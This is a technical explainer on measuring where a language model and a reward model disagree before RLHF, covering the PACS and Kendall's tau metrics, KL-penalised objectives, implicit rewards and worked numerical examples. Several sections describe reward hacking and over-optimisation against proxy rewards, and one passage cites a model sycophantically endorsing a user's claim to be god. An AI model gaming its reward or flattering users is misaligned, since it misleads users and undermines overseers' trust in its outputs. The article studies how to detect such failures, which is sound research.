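# Measuring where, and how much, a language model and a reward model disagree

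## What is being compared, and why disagreement might matter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. It involves two neural networks. The language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the reward model gives each response a single score that stands in for human judgment. Training then raises the probability of high-scoring responses. Disagreement metrics compare the probabilities with the scores, usually before that training starts, to find the prompts and responses where training on the score could do damage.

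*Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) proposes two metrics of this kind and argues that such disagreement deserves attention. The paper appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large general conference on AI. Its argument depends on some details of how the two networks work.

### How a language model gives a response a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so a three-token response with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09. For a response of several hundred tokens, the product is too small to work with easily, so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities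 instead, as does the example code in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For the three tokens above, this sum, called the summed log-probability of the response, is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41.

The absolute size of a response's summed log-probability means little, so a response can only be called likely in comparison with other responses. Among the examples that Liu and colleagues print, a response at −261.50 counts as high-probability and one at −462.00 as low-probability, though the model would almost never produce either one word for word.

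In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the language model is the policy, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. The base model is the policy before training on the reward, normally after developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. Its probabilities reflect which text tended to follow which in the training data, not the quality of a response, so a good answer in unusual wording can have a low probability.

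### How a reward model learns from pairs

People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to give one answer a mark out of ten, so developers sample two responses to the same prompt, usually from the base model, and ask a labeller to choose. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number.

To connect that number to the labellers' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

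$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair this means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The difference between the two scores is the margin. If the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, the formula gives a 73% chance that the labeller would choose it, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

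The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to both does not change the predicted preference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this holds even if the added amount differs from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not establish that the first answer is better. Any comparison of rewards with probabilities has to allow for this, and the simplest way is to compare only answers to the same prompt.

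### Training on the reward, with a penalty

In the last stage, the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to raise the average score. Raising the score alone would eventually lead to a bad policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response. This would happen even with a flawless reward model.

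The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model, and according to Lambert most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include one. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over the prompts in the training set. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over responses that the policy π produces, of the log of the ratio between its probability and the base model's. It is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how much reward a given departure has to earn. Besides preserving variety in the output, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, as Rafailov and colleagues note.

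This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. Real training only approximates the solution, but the formula shows plainly what it means to merge the two networks: multiply one by an exponential of the other.

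Suppose that only two responses are possible, and the base model gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%. If the reward model scores B two points higher than A, B's probability rises to 45% with β = 1 and to 86% with β = 0.5. Under the weaker penalty, the reward difference is enough to reverse the base model's preference. If the reward model instead scores A two points higher, A's probability rises from 90% to 98.5% with β = 1.

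### Proxy reward, gold reward and reward hacking

A warning system might be needed because the reward model can be wrong. It is a proxy for what people want, learned from a limited number of comparisons by labellers who make mistakes and have biases. Lambert's examples of typical failures are long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. He also cites the April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model warmly endorsed a user's claim to be both god and prophet. Preference data that give too much weight to being supportive can reinforce such behaviour.

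To measure the damage, an experimenter needs something closer to the truth than the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human labellers. Its score is the gold reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on 90% of those labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold reward rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that under reinforcement learning the gold reward roughly follows

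$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

with constants a and b that they fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and beyond that point further training on the proxy makes the policy worse by the gold standard.

The penalty did not fix this in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. It worked like stopping training early and did not measurably increase gold reward at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. A theoretical result is more hopeful. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove that a penalty of a different form guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, if the proxy correlates well enough with true reward to begin with. A penalty of either form applies one rule to all responses and does not identify where the reward model is wrong.

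When a policy does well on the proxy reward but badly on the true objective, researchers usually call it reward hacking, though they have had trouble defining the term precisely. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They called a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, which rules out practically every useful proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues use a weaker standard, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. Over-optimisation can begin sooner, because *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the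 regime in which true reward strictly decreases as proxy reward increases. For example, if true reward rises from the base policy's level of 0 to 1 and then falls to 0.4, the policy is over-optimised, but this is not hacking by Laidlaw's standard because 0.4 is still above 0.

The correlation in the Laidlaw definition covers only responses the base policy tends to produce, so the proxy may be wrong by any amount on responses it almost never produces. A high reward is therefore less trustworthy on a very improbable response than on an ordinary one, which is probably the best theoretical reason for looking at reward and probability together.

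### Agreement and conflict

*It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) had already shifted attention from the gap between reward model and humans to the gap between reward model and policy. It had two policies of different quality answer 1,000 instructions, then compared the choices of its best reward model with those of human annotators. They differed on roughly 40% of the pairs (35% in the paper's summary). Removing the instructions that caused the disagreements and retraining gave a better model. This is encouraging, but human labellers also disagree with each other. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two well-known projects, so some of the 40% may be noise in the human labels. The comparison also did not use the policy's probabilities. It showed that a reward model's errors on a policy's own answers harm training, but not whether a low probability alongside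 a high reward would have exposed those errors.

Liu and colleagues expect that it would. They consider a developer who wants to adapt a strong general model to a narrower or more sensitive task, using a reward model trained on noisy or limited data. They describe the training as merging two sources of knowledge, the base model's existing behavior and the reward signal.

The sources agree where a response is probable and scores high, or is improbable and scores low. The reward then reinforces what the base model was already doing, and Liu and colleagues consider the risk of new harm minimal. The two-response example above partly supports this view. The two-point lead in reward makes a small change when it raises the more probable response from 90% to 98.5%, but with a base model split 60 to 40, the same lead raises that response from 60% to 92%. Agreement guarantees only that the order of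 the responses stays the same. That is good if the base model has the order right, and the argument assumes a base model strong enough for that.

The two models may instead conflict, with a probable response getting a low reward or an improbable one getting a high reward. Training then works against the base model's tendencies. Liu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In "complementary knowledge", the reward model has learned something that the base model lacks, and the correction is an improvement. In "shared ignorance", one or both models lack the knowledge that the case requires, and the reward may push the policy in the wrong direction.

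Four cases from a safety exercise illustrate this. The two networks in the exercise were trained on mostly different categories of harm. Each case is a response to a request for help with something harmful.

| Case | Summed log-probability | Proxy reward | The response in fact | What training on the reward does | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −462.00 (low) | 3.48 (high) | Harmless | Promotes a safe answer | Complementary knowledge |
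| 2 | −412.30 (low) | 3.91 (high) | Harmful, in a category new to both networks | Promotes a harmful answer | Shared ignorance |
| 3 | −261.50 (high) | −1.95 (low) | Harmful, in a category that only the reward model had seen | Suppresses a harmful answer | Complementary knowledge |
| 4 | −288.25 (high) | −3.69 (low) | Harmless, in a category new to both networks | Suppresses a safe answer | Shared ignorance |

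A reader with only the numbers would have no reason to trust case 1 over case 2, and cases 3 and 4 are just as hard to tell apart. In each pair, the mistaken reward is the more extreme one (3.91 against 3.48, and −3.69 against −1.95). These are single examples on different prompts, so they don't establish a general rule.

The name "shared ignorance" is slightly misleading, because only the reward is wrong in cases 2 and 4. The base model correctly gives the harmful answer a low probability and the harmless one a high probability. The networks share a gap in their training data, so the base model may be right by luck, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the low probability in case 2 may have unrelated causes. If both networks erred in the same direction, giving a harmful answer a high probability and a high reward, they would agree, and no measure of conflict would detect the error.

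A measure of conflict also cannot sort the four cases. The Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS), which Liu and colleagues use for single responses, is an absolute difference, so it does not record whether the reward or the probability was higher. Keeping the sign would separate the first two cases from the last two, but each group would still contain a helpful correction and a harmful one. Somebody has to know whether the response is good to tell those apart. Liu and colleagues accept this and treat every high-conflict response as a candidate for human review. How often each case occurs therefore matters in practice, because a reviewer who mostly sees cases 1 and 3 will mostly be confirming rewards that were already correct. The main text of the paper gives examples of the cases but no count of them.

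The metrics therefore have a more modest purpose than finding errors. For a given prompt and set of responses, PACS scores each response separately to show which ones the two models disagree about. To measure how far the ranking of the whole set by probability differs from the ranking by reward, Liu and colleagues use Kendall's τ, a standard statistic that counts the pairs of responses ranked the same way and the pairs ranked in opposite ways. Suppose both networks put eight responses in nearly the same order, except for one that is the least probable and has the highest reward. The rankings as a whole still largely agree, so without a score for each response it is easy to miss the one that training will promote most strongly despite its low probability under the base model.

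## Choosing the responses and the scores to compare

PACS and Kendall's τ both use several responses to one prompt, each with a reward and a score for how strongly the language model favours it. The reward model outputs the reward directly. There are several ways to compute the language model's score, and they can rank the same responses in nearly opposite orders.

### Summed and per-token log-probability

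The simplest choice is the summed log-probability under the base model. No token has a log-probability above zero, so the sum can only fall as a response gets longer. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the per-token log-probability, which measures how predictable the text is on average. Here are six invented responses to one prompt:

| Response | Tokens | Summed log-probability | Per-token log-probability | Reward |
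|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −60 | −1.50 | 0.2 |
| B | 60 | −84 | −1.40 | 0.8 |
| C | 80 | −104 | −1.30 | 1.1 |
| D | 100 | −120 | −1.20 | 1.9 |
| E | 120 | −132 | −1.10 | 2.4 |
| F | 50 | −110 | −2.20 | 2.9 |

Response F is an odd text that the reward model overrates. The reward rises with length across responses A to E, a common bias in reward models.

Ranking the responses by summed log-probability gives the order A, B, C, F, D, E. Ranking them by reward gives F, E, D, C, B, A, so the two models seem to disagree about nearly every pair, and F doesn't stand out because it is in the middle of the language model's list. Ranking by per-token log-probability gives E, D, C, B, A, F, which matches the reward order except that F is last instead of first.

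Dividing by length, though, can favor responses padded with predictable text. Suppose we add 40 tokens of stock phrases to response A, each with a log-probability of −0.1. The sum falls only from −60 to −64, but the per-token figure improves from −1.50 to −0.80, the best in the table. If the reward model gives higher scores to longer responses, the padding may raise that score too, and the two models will then agree because of the padding.

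Some training methods also use the per-token figure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SimPO, which takes a response's average log-probability per token as its reward and aims for a set margin between the rewards of the better and the worse response.

Liu and colleagues write their metrics in terms of log π_base(y|x). The values in their four printed cases are far too large in magnitude to be per-token figures, so they must be sums over the whole response. The four responses are all 80 to 100 words long, so length does not explain the contrast between them. The two low-probability responses average about −5.1 and −5.2 per word, and the two high-probability ones about −2.7 and −3.3. Eight samples for a single prompt may vary in length much more, and the sum would then partly measure length.

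### The optimum of the penalised objective

The training objective gives a reason to keep the sum. Its exact solution takes only a few lines to derive, and Rafailov and colleagues set them out in an appendix. For one prompt x, the policy π should maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

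$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right does not add up to one over all responses, so call its total Z(x) and define π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) e^{r(x,y)/β} / Z(x), which does. The expression becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\big) - \log Z(x).$$

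Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The formula adds the base model's preference to the reward's preference. If one response's summed log-probability is 50 lower than another's, its reward must be 50β higher for the two to become equally likely under the policy. The base model's log-probability therefore measures how far the reward would have to move the policy from its starting point. The formula requires the log-probability summed over tokens, not the average per token.

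The size of β matters a great deal. The next table shows each response's summed log-probability plus r/β. It omits log Z(x), which is the same for every response and so does not affect the order.

| Response | Base model | Optimum with β = 0.1 | Optimum with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −60 | −58 | −40 |
| B | −84 | −76 | −4 |
| C | −104 | −93 | 6 |
| D | −120 | −101 | 70 |
| E | −132 | −108 | 108 |
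| F | −110 | −81 | 180 |

With β = 0.1, F overtakes C but stays behind A and B. With β = 0.01, the order matches that of the rewards exactly, with F first. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default, while *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.01 when applying the same method to models that reason before answering. Neither PACS nor τ includes β, so the same PACS or τ score can accompany a small, harmless change in the order in one training run and a complete reversal in another.

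Liu and colleagues motivate PACS with a shorter version of the optimum, π_r(y|x) ∝ exp(r(x,y)), which omits β and π_base and for which they cite Rafailov and colleagues among others. Omitting β matters little, since PACS puts both numbers on a common scale anyway. Omitting π_base is more serious, because the short version holds only if the base model gives every response the same probability. The reward could not conflict with such a base model, which would favor no response over another, and PACS could not even be computed, since it divides by the spread of the log-probabilities, which would be zero. The metric can still be useful, but the full formula justifies it better, because a conflict is a case where the two terms on the right-hand side of the comparison above have opposite signs.

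### The implicit reward

Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. At the optimum, it equals the actual reward minus β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt. In the earlier two-response example with β = 1, a two-point lead in reward raised B's probability from 10% to about 45%. The implicit rewards are log(0.549/0.9) = −0.49 for A and log(0.451/0.1) = 1.51 for B, and their difference of 2 matches B's lead in actual reward.

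One test of a trained policy is whether its implicit rewards for several responses to one prompt differ by the same amounts as the reward model's scores. If they do, the policy has followed the reward model on those responses. If they don't, training may have stopped early or never produced such responses. The test cannot show whether the reward model was right, because a policy that has perfectly learned a bad reward will also pass.

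Ranking the responses by the trained policy's probability would be a poor test of the same thing. In the six-response example with β = 0.1, the policy is exactly optimal and still ranks A above F. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, prove for a family of methods that train on ranked lists that, under their assumptions, the implicit reward at the optimum never reverses the true order of the responses. The policy's probabilities are guaranteed to keep that order only if β is small enough, or if the reference model is uniform or already agrees with the order. For the six responses, β would have to be 0.015 or less, a limit set by B and C, whose rewards differ by only 0.3.

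The implicit reward can't be used for screening before training, because the policy and the base model are then the same network and the log-ratio is zero for every response. A developer whose base model has already had some preference training can compare it with its earlier version, if that version is available. If it isn't, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the reference probability to 1 for every response, whatever its length, so the implicit reward is just the policy's own log-probability. No real language model gives every response the same probability. Even one that picked every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would give a 40-token response a log-probability of about −433 and a 120-token response one of about −1,298. Using a real reference model removes much of the effect of length, because its log-probability also falls with every token.

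*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) writes the implicit reward as a sum over tokens, where each term is the difference between the token's log-probabilities under the trained policy and the reference model. A developer can therefore see which tokens account for a high implicit reward, which a reward model's single score doesn't show.

Rafailov and colleagues developed the implicit reward for direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Every policy trained this way can also serve as a reward model, but usually not a very good one. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle varied preferences, a DPO-trained model based on Llama 3.1 8B scores 55.4 on average, while a dedicated reward model based on the same Llama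 model scores 64.7. The two were trained on different data, so the comparison does not show whether DPO caused the gap.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, on the same preference data and with the same loss. The two types differed only in how they computed the score. The explicit models applied one extra layer to the network's internal state, while the implicit models used the log-ratio. The researchers then measured how often each type scored the preferred response higher. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones on new examples similar to the training data, and worse still when the responses were paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both types, the implicit models did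 as well or better.

A policy can rank answers correctly by implicit reward while giving all the correct ones a negligible probability. Razin and colleagues found this when testing a popular explanation, that an implicit reward model has the harder job of learning to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but the implicit model could not generate a single valid route.

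Their favoured explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact tokens than explicit rewards do. When training raises the implicit reward of one response, the implicit reward of a paraphrase may stay the same or even fall. A gap between implicit and explicit reward may therefore come from wording alone. One easy check is to paraphrase the response and score it again.

### Correcting for how common a response is

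Raw log-probability has the same problem with wording. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, but a language model will produce the first far more often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues use this example in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (July 2026) to argue that a model's probabilities mix how correct an answer is with how common its wording is, and they propose subtracting the effect of the wording.

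Their reasoning goes roughly as follows. The probability of an answer is the probability that the model takes it to be correct, multiplied by how readily the model uses those words for a correct answer. Suppose that the model is 95% sure of both terms, and uses "heart attack" 60% of the time and "myocardial infarction" 5% of the time. The answers then have probabilities of 0.57 and 0.0475. Now ask the model for a *wrong* answer. If it uses the words just as readily there, the probabilities are 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Dividing the first set by the second gives 19 for both terms, which is exactly the odds of 95 to 5 that the model gives to each being correct. The corrected score is the logarithm of this ratio:

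$$s(x,y) = \log p(y \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(y \mid \text{prompt for a wrong answer}).$$

The assumption that a model is equally likely to use certain words in right and wrong answers cannot be checked. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this and add that models get little training in giving wrong answers on request. They also try a correction that needs less computation, which subtracts the log-probability of the response without a prompt.

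To test the corrections, they took fixed sets of correct and incorrect responses and asked how often each score puts a random correct response above a random incorrect one (50% is chance). They also measured the correlation between each score and the same model's yes-or-no verdict on the response. The results before any training were:

| Score | Following instructions | Python coding | Examples of a category |
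|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability | 57.5%, correlation 0.16 | 65.7%, correlation 0.34 | 66.9%, correlation 0.32 |
| Minus log-probability without a prompt | 81.0%, correlation 0.44 | 72.9%, correlation 0.22 | 77.7%, correlation 0.50 |
| Minus log-probability as a wrong answer | 64.5%, correlation 0.25 | 71.1%, correlation 0.39 | 81.2%, correlation 0.48 |

The gains from both corrections are large, except that on coding the correlation without a prompt falls from 0.34 to 0.22. This contradicts the paper's text, which claims that both corrections improve both measures on every task. The test set for following instructions has only 20 prompts, and part of the gain there probably comes from length. Rodriguez and colleagues note that some incorrect responses had high raw probabilities partly because they were short and generic, and both terms of the corrected score fall with every token.

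The quality judgments in this study come from the language model itself, not a separate reward model, so the results support frequency correction for PACS or τ only indirectly. The correction suits the question of whether the language model rates an answer as correct. It may be harmful for catching a response like F, because it raises the scores of rare text, and rarity may be the only sign that something is wrong. The plain sum is still the right quantity for measuring how strong the reward's influence must be.

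### Which responses to score

In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues sample eight responses from the base policy for every prompt in the training set. Reinforcement learning starts with responses like these, so conflicts among them affect training early. But the sample may miss the most dangerous responses. If one kind of overrated response makes up 1% of what the base model produces for a prompt, eight samples have an 8% chance of including one, 64 samples have a 47% chance, and a 95% chance takes about 300. With eight samples for each of 10,000 such prompts, about 770 prompts would still yield an example, which may be enough to discover the fault but not to find every prompt that has it. Training can later make these overrated responses common, which is a reason to sample again from the partly trained policy.

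More samples also give finer comparisons. N responses form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses form six pairs and eight form 28. The datasets that Liu and colleagues use have two responses per prompt, which form only one pair, so the two rankings either agree completely or disagree completely.

Ready-made responses are easy to obtain, and they can include text that the policy would rarely write. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted such text, so for the coding task they rewrote the variable names of the correct programs in capitals, which keeps a program correct but makes it less probable. Haldar and colleagues had five other models of varying ability answer each prompt, scored the answers with a reward model, and kept only the lists in which neighbouring scores were well apart. This filter removes near-ties, where a small error in the reward would change the order.

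A base model may give a good response from another model a low probability because of its style, and the metric then counts a difference in phrasing as a disagreement. Mixing such responses with the base model's own samples makes this worse, because the two groups will differ in probability regardless of quality. When the model that produced their preference data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their reference model on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch. In a disagreement metric, that step would also change the base model being studied, so it makes sense only if training will start from the fine-tuned version.

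Sampling also requires a temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities of the next token. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 91%, 7% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and 52%, 28% and 20% at temperature 2. Over a hundred tokens, a low temperature produces near-copies whose small differences in score mean little, while a high temperature produces garbled text unlike anything in either network's training data. Liu and colleagues do not state their temperature in the main text. The sensible default is the temperature that the reinforcement learning will use. If the penalty uses the model's distribution at temperature 1, the log-probabilities should also be computed at temperature 1, whatever the sampling temperature, because log-probabilities computed at 0.5 describe a different policy.

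### Hidden log-probabilities and reasoning models

Some commercial services return a model's text without its log-probabilities. A developer can estimate the probability of a one-word answer by counting how often it appears in many samples, but response A above has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶ and would never appear twice. The developer can instead score the responses with an open model, but this measures the open model's preferences. The developer can also ask the commercial model whether each response is good, but its verdicts are a poor substitute for its probabilities. In experiments by Rodriguez and colleagues, the correlation between such verdicts and the raw log-probability was between 0.16 and 0.34.

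Reasoning models raise a harder problem, even when every log-probability is available. They write a long reasoning trace before the answer, and many different traces can lead to the same answer. The probability of the answer y is a sum over all traces t:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_t \pi(t\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,t).$$

There are far too many reasoning traces to add up. Zhu and colleagues explain that preference training usually samples one trace and uses the joint probability of that trace and its answer. They measured how unstable this is by drawing five responses to each question with reasoning and five without. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the variance of the summed log-probability was ten times higher with reasoning. For two others, it was 3.7 and 1.2 times higher. The traces made up 55% to 64% of the tokens and were less predictable per token than the answers. A metric built on the joint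 probability would therefore mostly measure the trace, while the preference judgments in their training data concern only the final answer.

Zhu and colleagues also compute the probability of the answer after an empty trace, which they create by adding a pair of markers to the prompt that opens and immediately closes the reasoning. This removes the randomness of the trace, but the result describes how the model behaves without reasoning. For training, they average the two losses and report gains of up to 7.8 points on a benchmark of chat quality. Averaging improved the training signal, but they did not test either figure as a measure of conflict.

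Averaging over several traces gives a better estimate of the answer's log-probability than using one. The developer samples K traces for the prompt, computes the probability of the same answer after each one, averages those probabilities and takes the logarithm. With few traces, the estimate is too low on average. Suppose that half of all traces make an answer 80% likely and the other half make it 1% likely. The true probability is 40.5%, and its logarithm is −0.90. The estimate averages −2.41 with one trace and −1.66 with two. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) trains reasoning models with lower bounds of this kind, which tighten as the number of traces grows.

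For long answers, a few traces may not be enough. The summed log-probability of a 300-token answer can differ by dozens of units between traces, so the average depends almost entirely on the trace that gives the answer the highest probability. The trace that originally produced the answer is usually that trace, so including it for some responses and not others would distort the ranking. Using the same set of fresh traces for all responses to a prompt avoids this, but requires K scoring passes for each response.

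## Scoring a single response

PACS gives each response its own number, but computing that number requires several responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues sample N responses from the base model and obtain a reward rᵢ and a log-probability ℓᵢ for each. The next step is to compute the mean and the standard deviation of the N rewards, and the same for the N log-probabilities. Subtracting the mean from a score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the standardised score, which measures how far a response is above or below the average for its prompt. PACS is the absolute difference between the two standardised scores:

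$$\text{PACS}(x,y_i) = \left|\,\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\,\right|.$$

A score of zero means the response is equally far from the average on both measures, in the same direction. A response scores 2, for example, if its reward is one standard deviation above the average and its log-probability is one standard deviation below.

### Why raw scores cannot be subtracted

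Rewards and log-probabilities are on very different scales. In the six-response example from the previous section, the rewards run from 0.2 to 2.9 and the summed log-probabilities from −60 to −132. Subtracting the log-probability from the reward gives 60.2 for A, 84.8 for B, 105.1 for C, 121.9 for D, 134.4 for E and 112.9 for F. Ranking the responses from the largest difference to the smallest puts them in order from least to most probable, and the rewards have no effect on that order.

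Per-token log-probabilities are closer in size to the rewards, and with them the raw difference is largest for F, at 5.1. But this result depends on the reward scale's arbitrary zero point. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards, so lowering every reward by five points would leave it unchanged. The raw difference for F would then be 0.1, the smallest of the six in absolute size, and A would have the largest, at 3.3.

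The unit of the reward is also partly conventional. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) notes that multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policies unchanged. With a KL penalty, this holds if β is multiplied by the same factor. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change PACS, and neither does doing the same to the log-probabilities.

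### The six responses

The rewards in the example have a mean of 1.55 and a standard deviation of 0.936. The per-token log-probabilities have a mean of −1.45 and a standard deviation of 0.359. For F, the standardised reward is (2.9 − 1.55)/0.936 = 1.44 and the standardised log-probability is (−2.20 + 1.45)/0.359 = −2.09, so PACS is 3.53. The table gives the results for all six, calculated from unrounded values.

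| Response | Standardised reward | Standardised per-token log-probability | PACS, per-token | Standardised summed log-probability | PACS, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.44 | −0.14 | 1.30 | 1.76 | 3.20 |
| B | −0.80 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 1.55 |
| C | −0.48 | 0.42 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.32 | −0.77 | 1.15 |
| E | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.07 | −1.28 | 2.19 |
| F | 1.44 | −2.09 | 3.53 | −0.35 | 1.79 |

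PACS gives its highest score to F, the overrated text, when it uses the per-token log-probability. When it uses the summed log-probability, A scores highest, followed by E and then F. A is a plain, short answer with nothing wrong with it, and its shortness gives it both the highest summed log-probability and the lowest reward. A reviewer with time for only one response per prompt would therefore read A instead of F if the scores used the sum.

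The scores of the other responses also depend on F. F's very low per-token log-probability pulls the average down, so A looks nearly average in probability although it is the least probable of the remaining five. If we remove F and standardise again, PACS for A falls from 1.30 to 0.04, and no response scores above 0.23. A moderate score may therefore result from another response being extreme.

Several faulty responses can also hide one another, which statisticians call masking. Suppose the set consists of A to E and three responses with the same scores as F. The per-token PACS of each of the three falls to 2.26, and A's rises to 1.99. PACS is best at finding a fault that is rare among the samples. If training has already made the fault common, it may appear many times in a new sample from the partly trained policy and have a less extreme score.

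### The direction of the conflict

Taking the absolute value removes the sign, which shows the direction of the conflict. With the sign kept, F would score +3.53 using the per-token figure, because its reward is high relative to its probability, and A would score −1.30. Keeping the sign takes no extra work and lets a developer review overrated and underrated responses separately. Using the summed figure, a list of the positive scores would contain E, F and D, so F would move from third place to second and A would drop out.

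However, the sign does not predict whether training will make a response more or less likely. At the optimum, training multiplies a response's probability by e^{r/β}/Z(x), which does not depend on where the language model ranks that response. In the example, E's signed score is slightly negative (−0.07 with the per-token figure), but training would still multiply its probability by a larger factor than that of any other response except F.

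A high PACS also doesn't always mean that one model scores the response above average and the other below. With the per-token figure, both models score A below average, but by different amounts. A response with standardised scores of 2.5 and 0.5 has a PACS of 2 even though both scores are above average, and a response with scores of 1 and −1 has the same PACS. Both standardised scores are therefore worth recording along with PACS.

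### When the rewards barely differ

Dividing by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards removes information about how much those rewards differ. Suppose we shrink the differences between the six rewards by a factor of 100, so that F leads A by 0.027 points instead of 2.7. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 50.7% chance that a labeller would prefer F to A, down from 93.7%, and a policy trained with the same β would follow the reward model's ranking much less. But F's PACS is still 3.53, and every other score is unchanged too.

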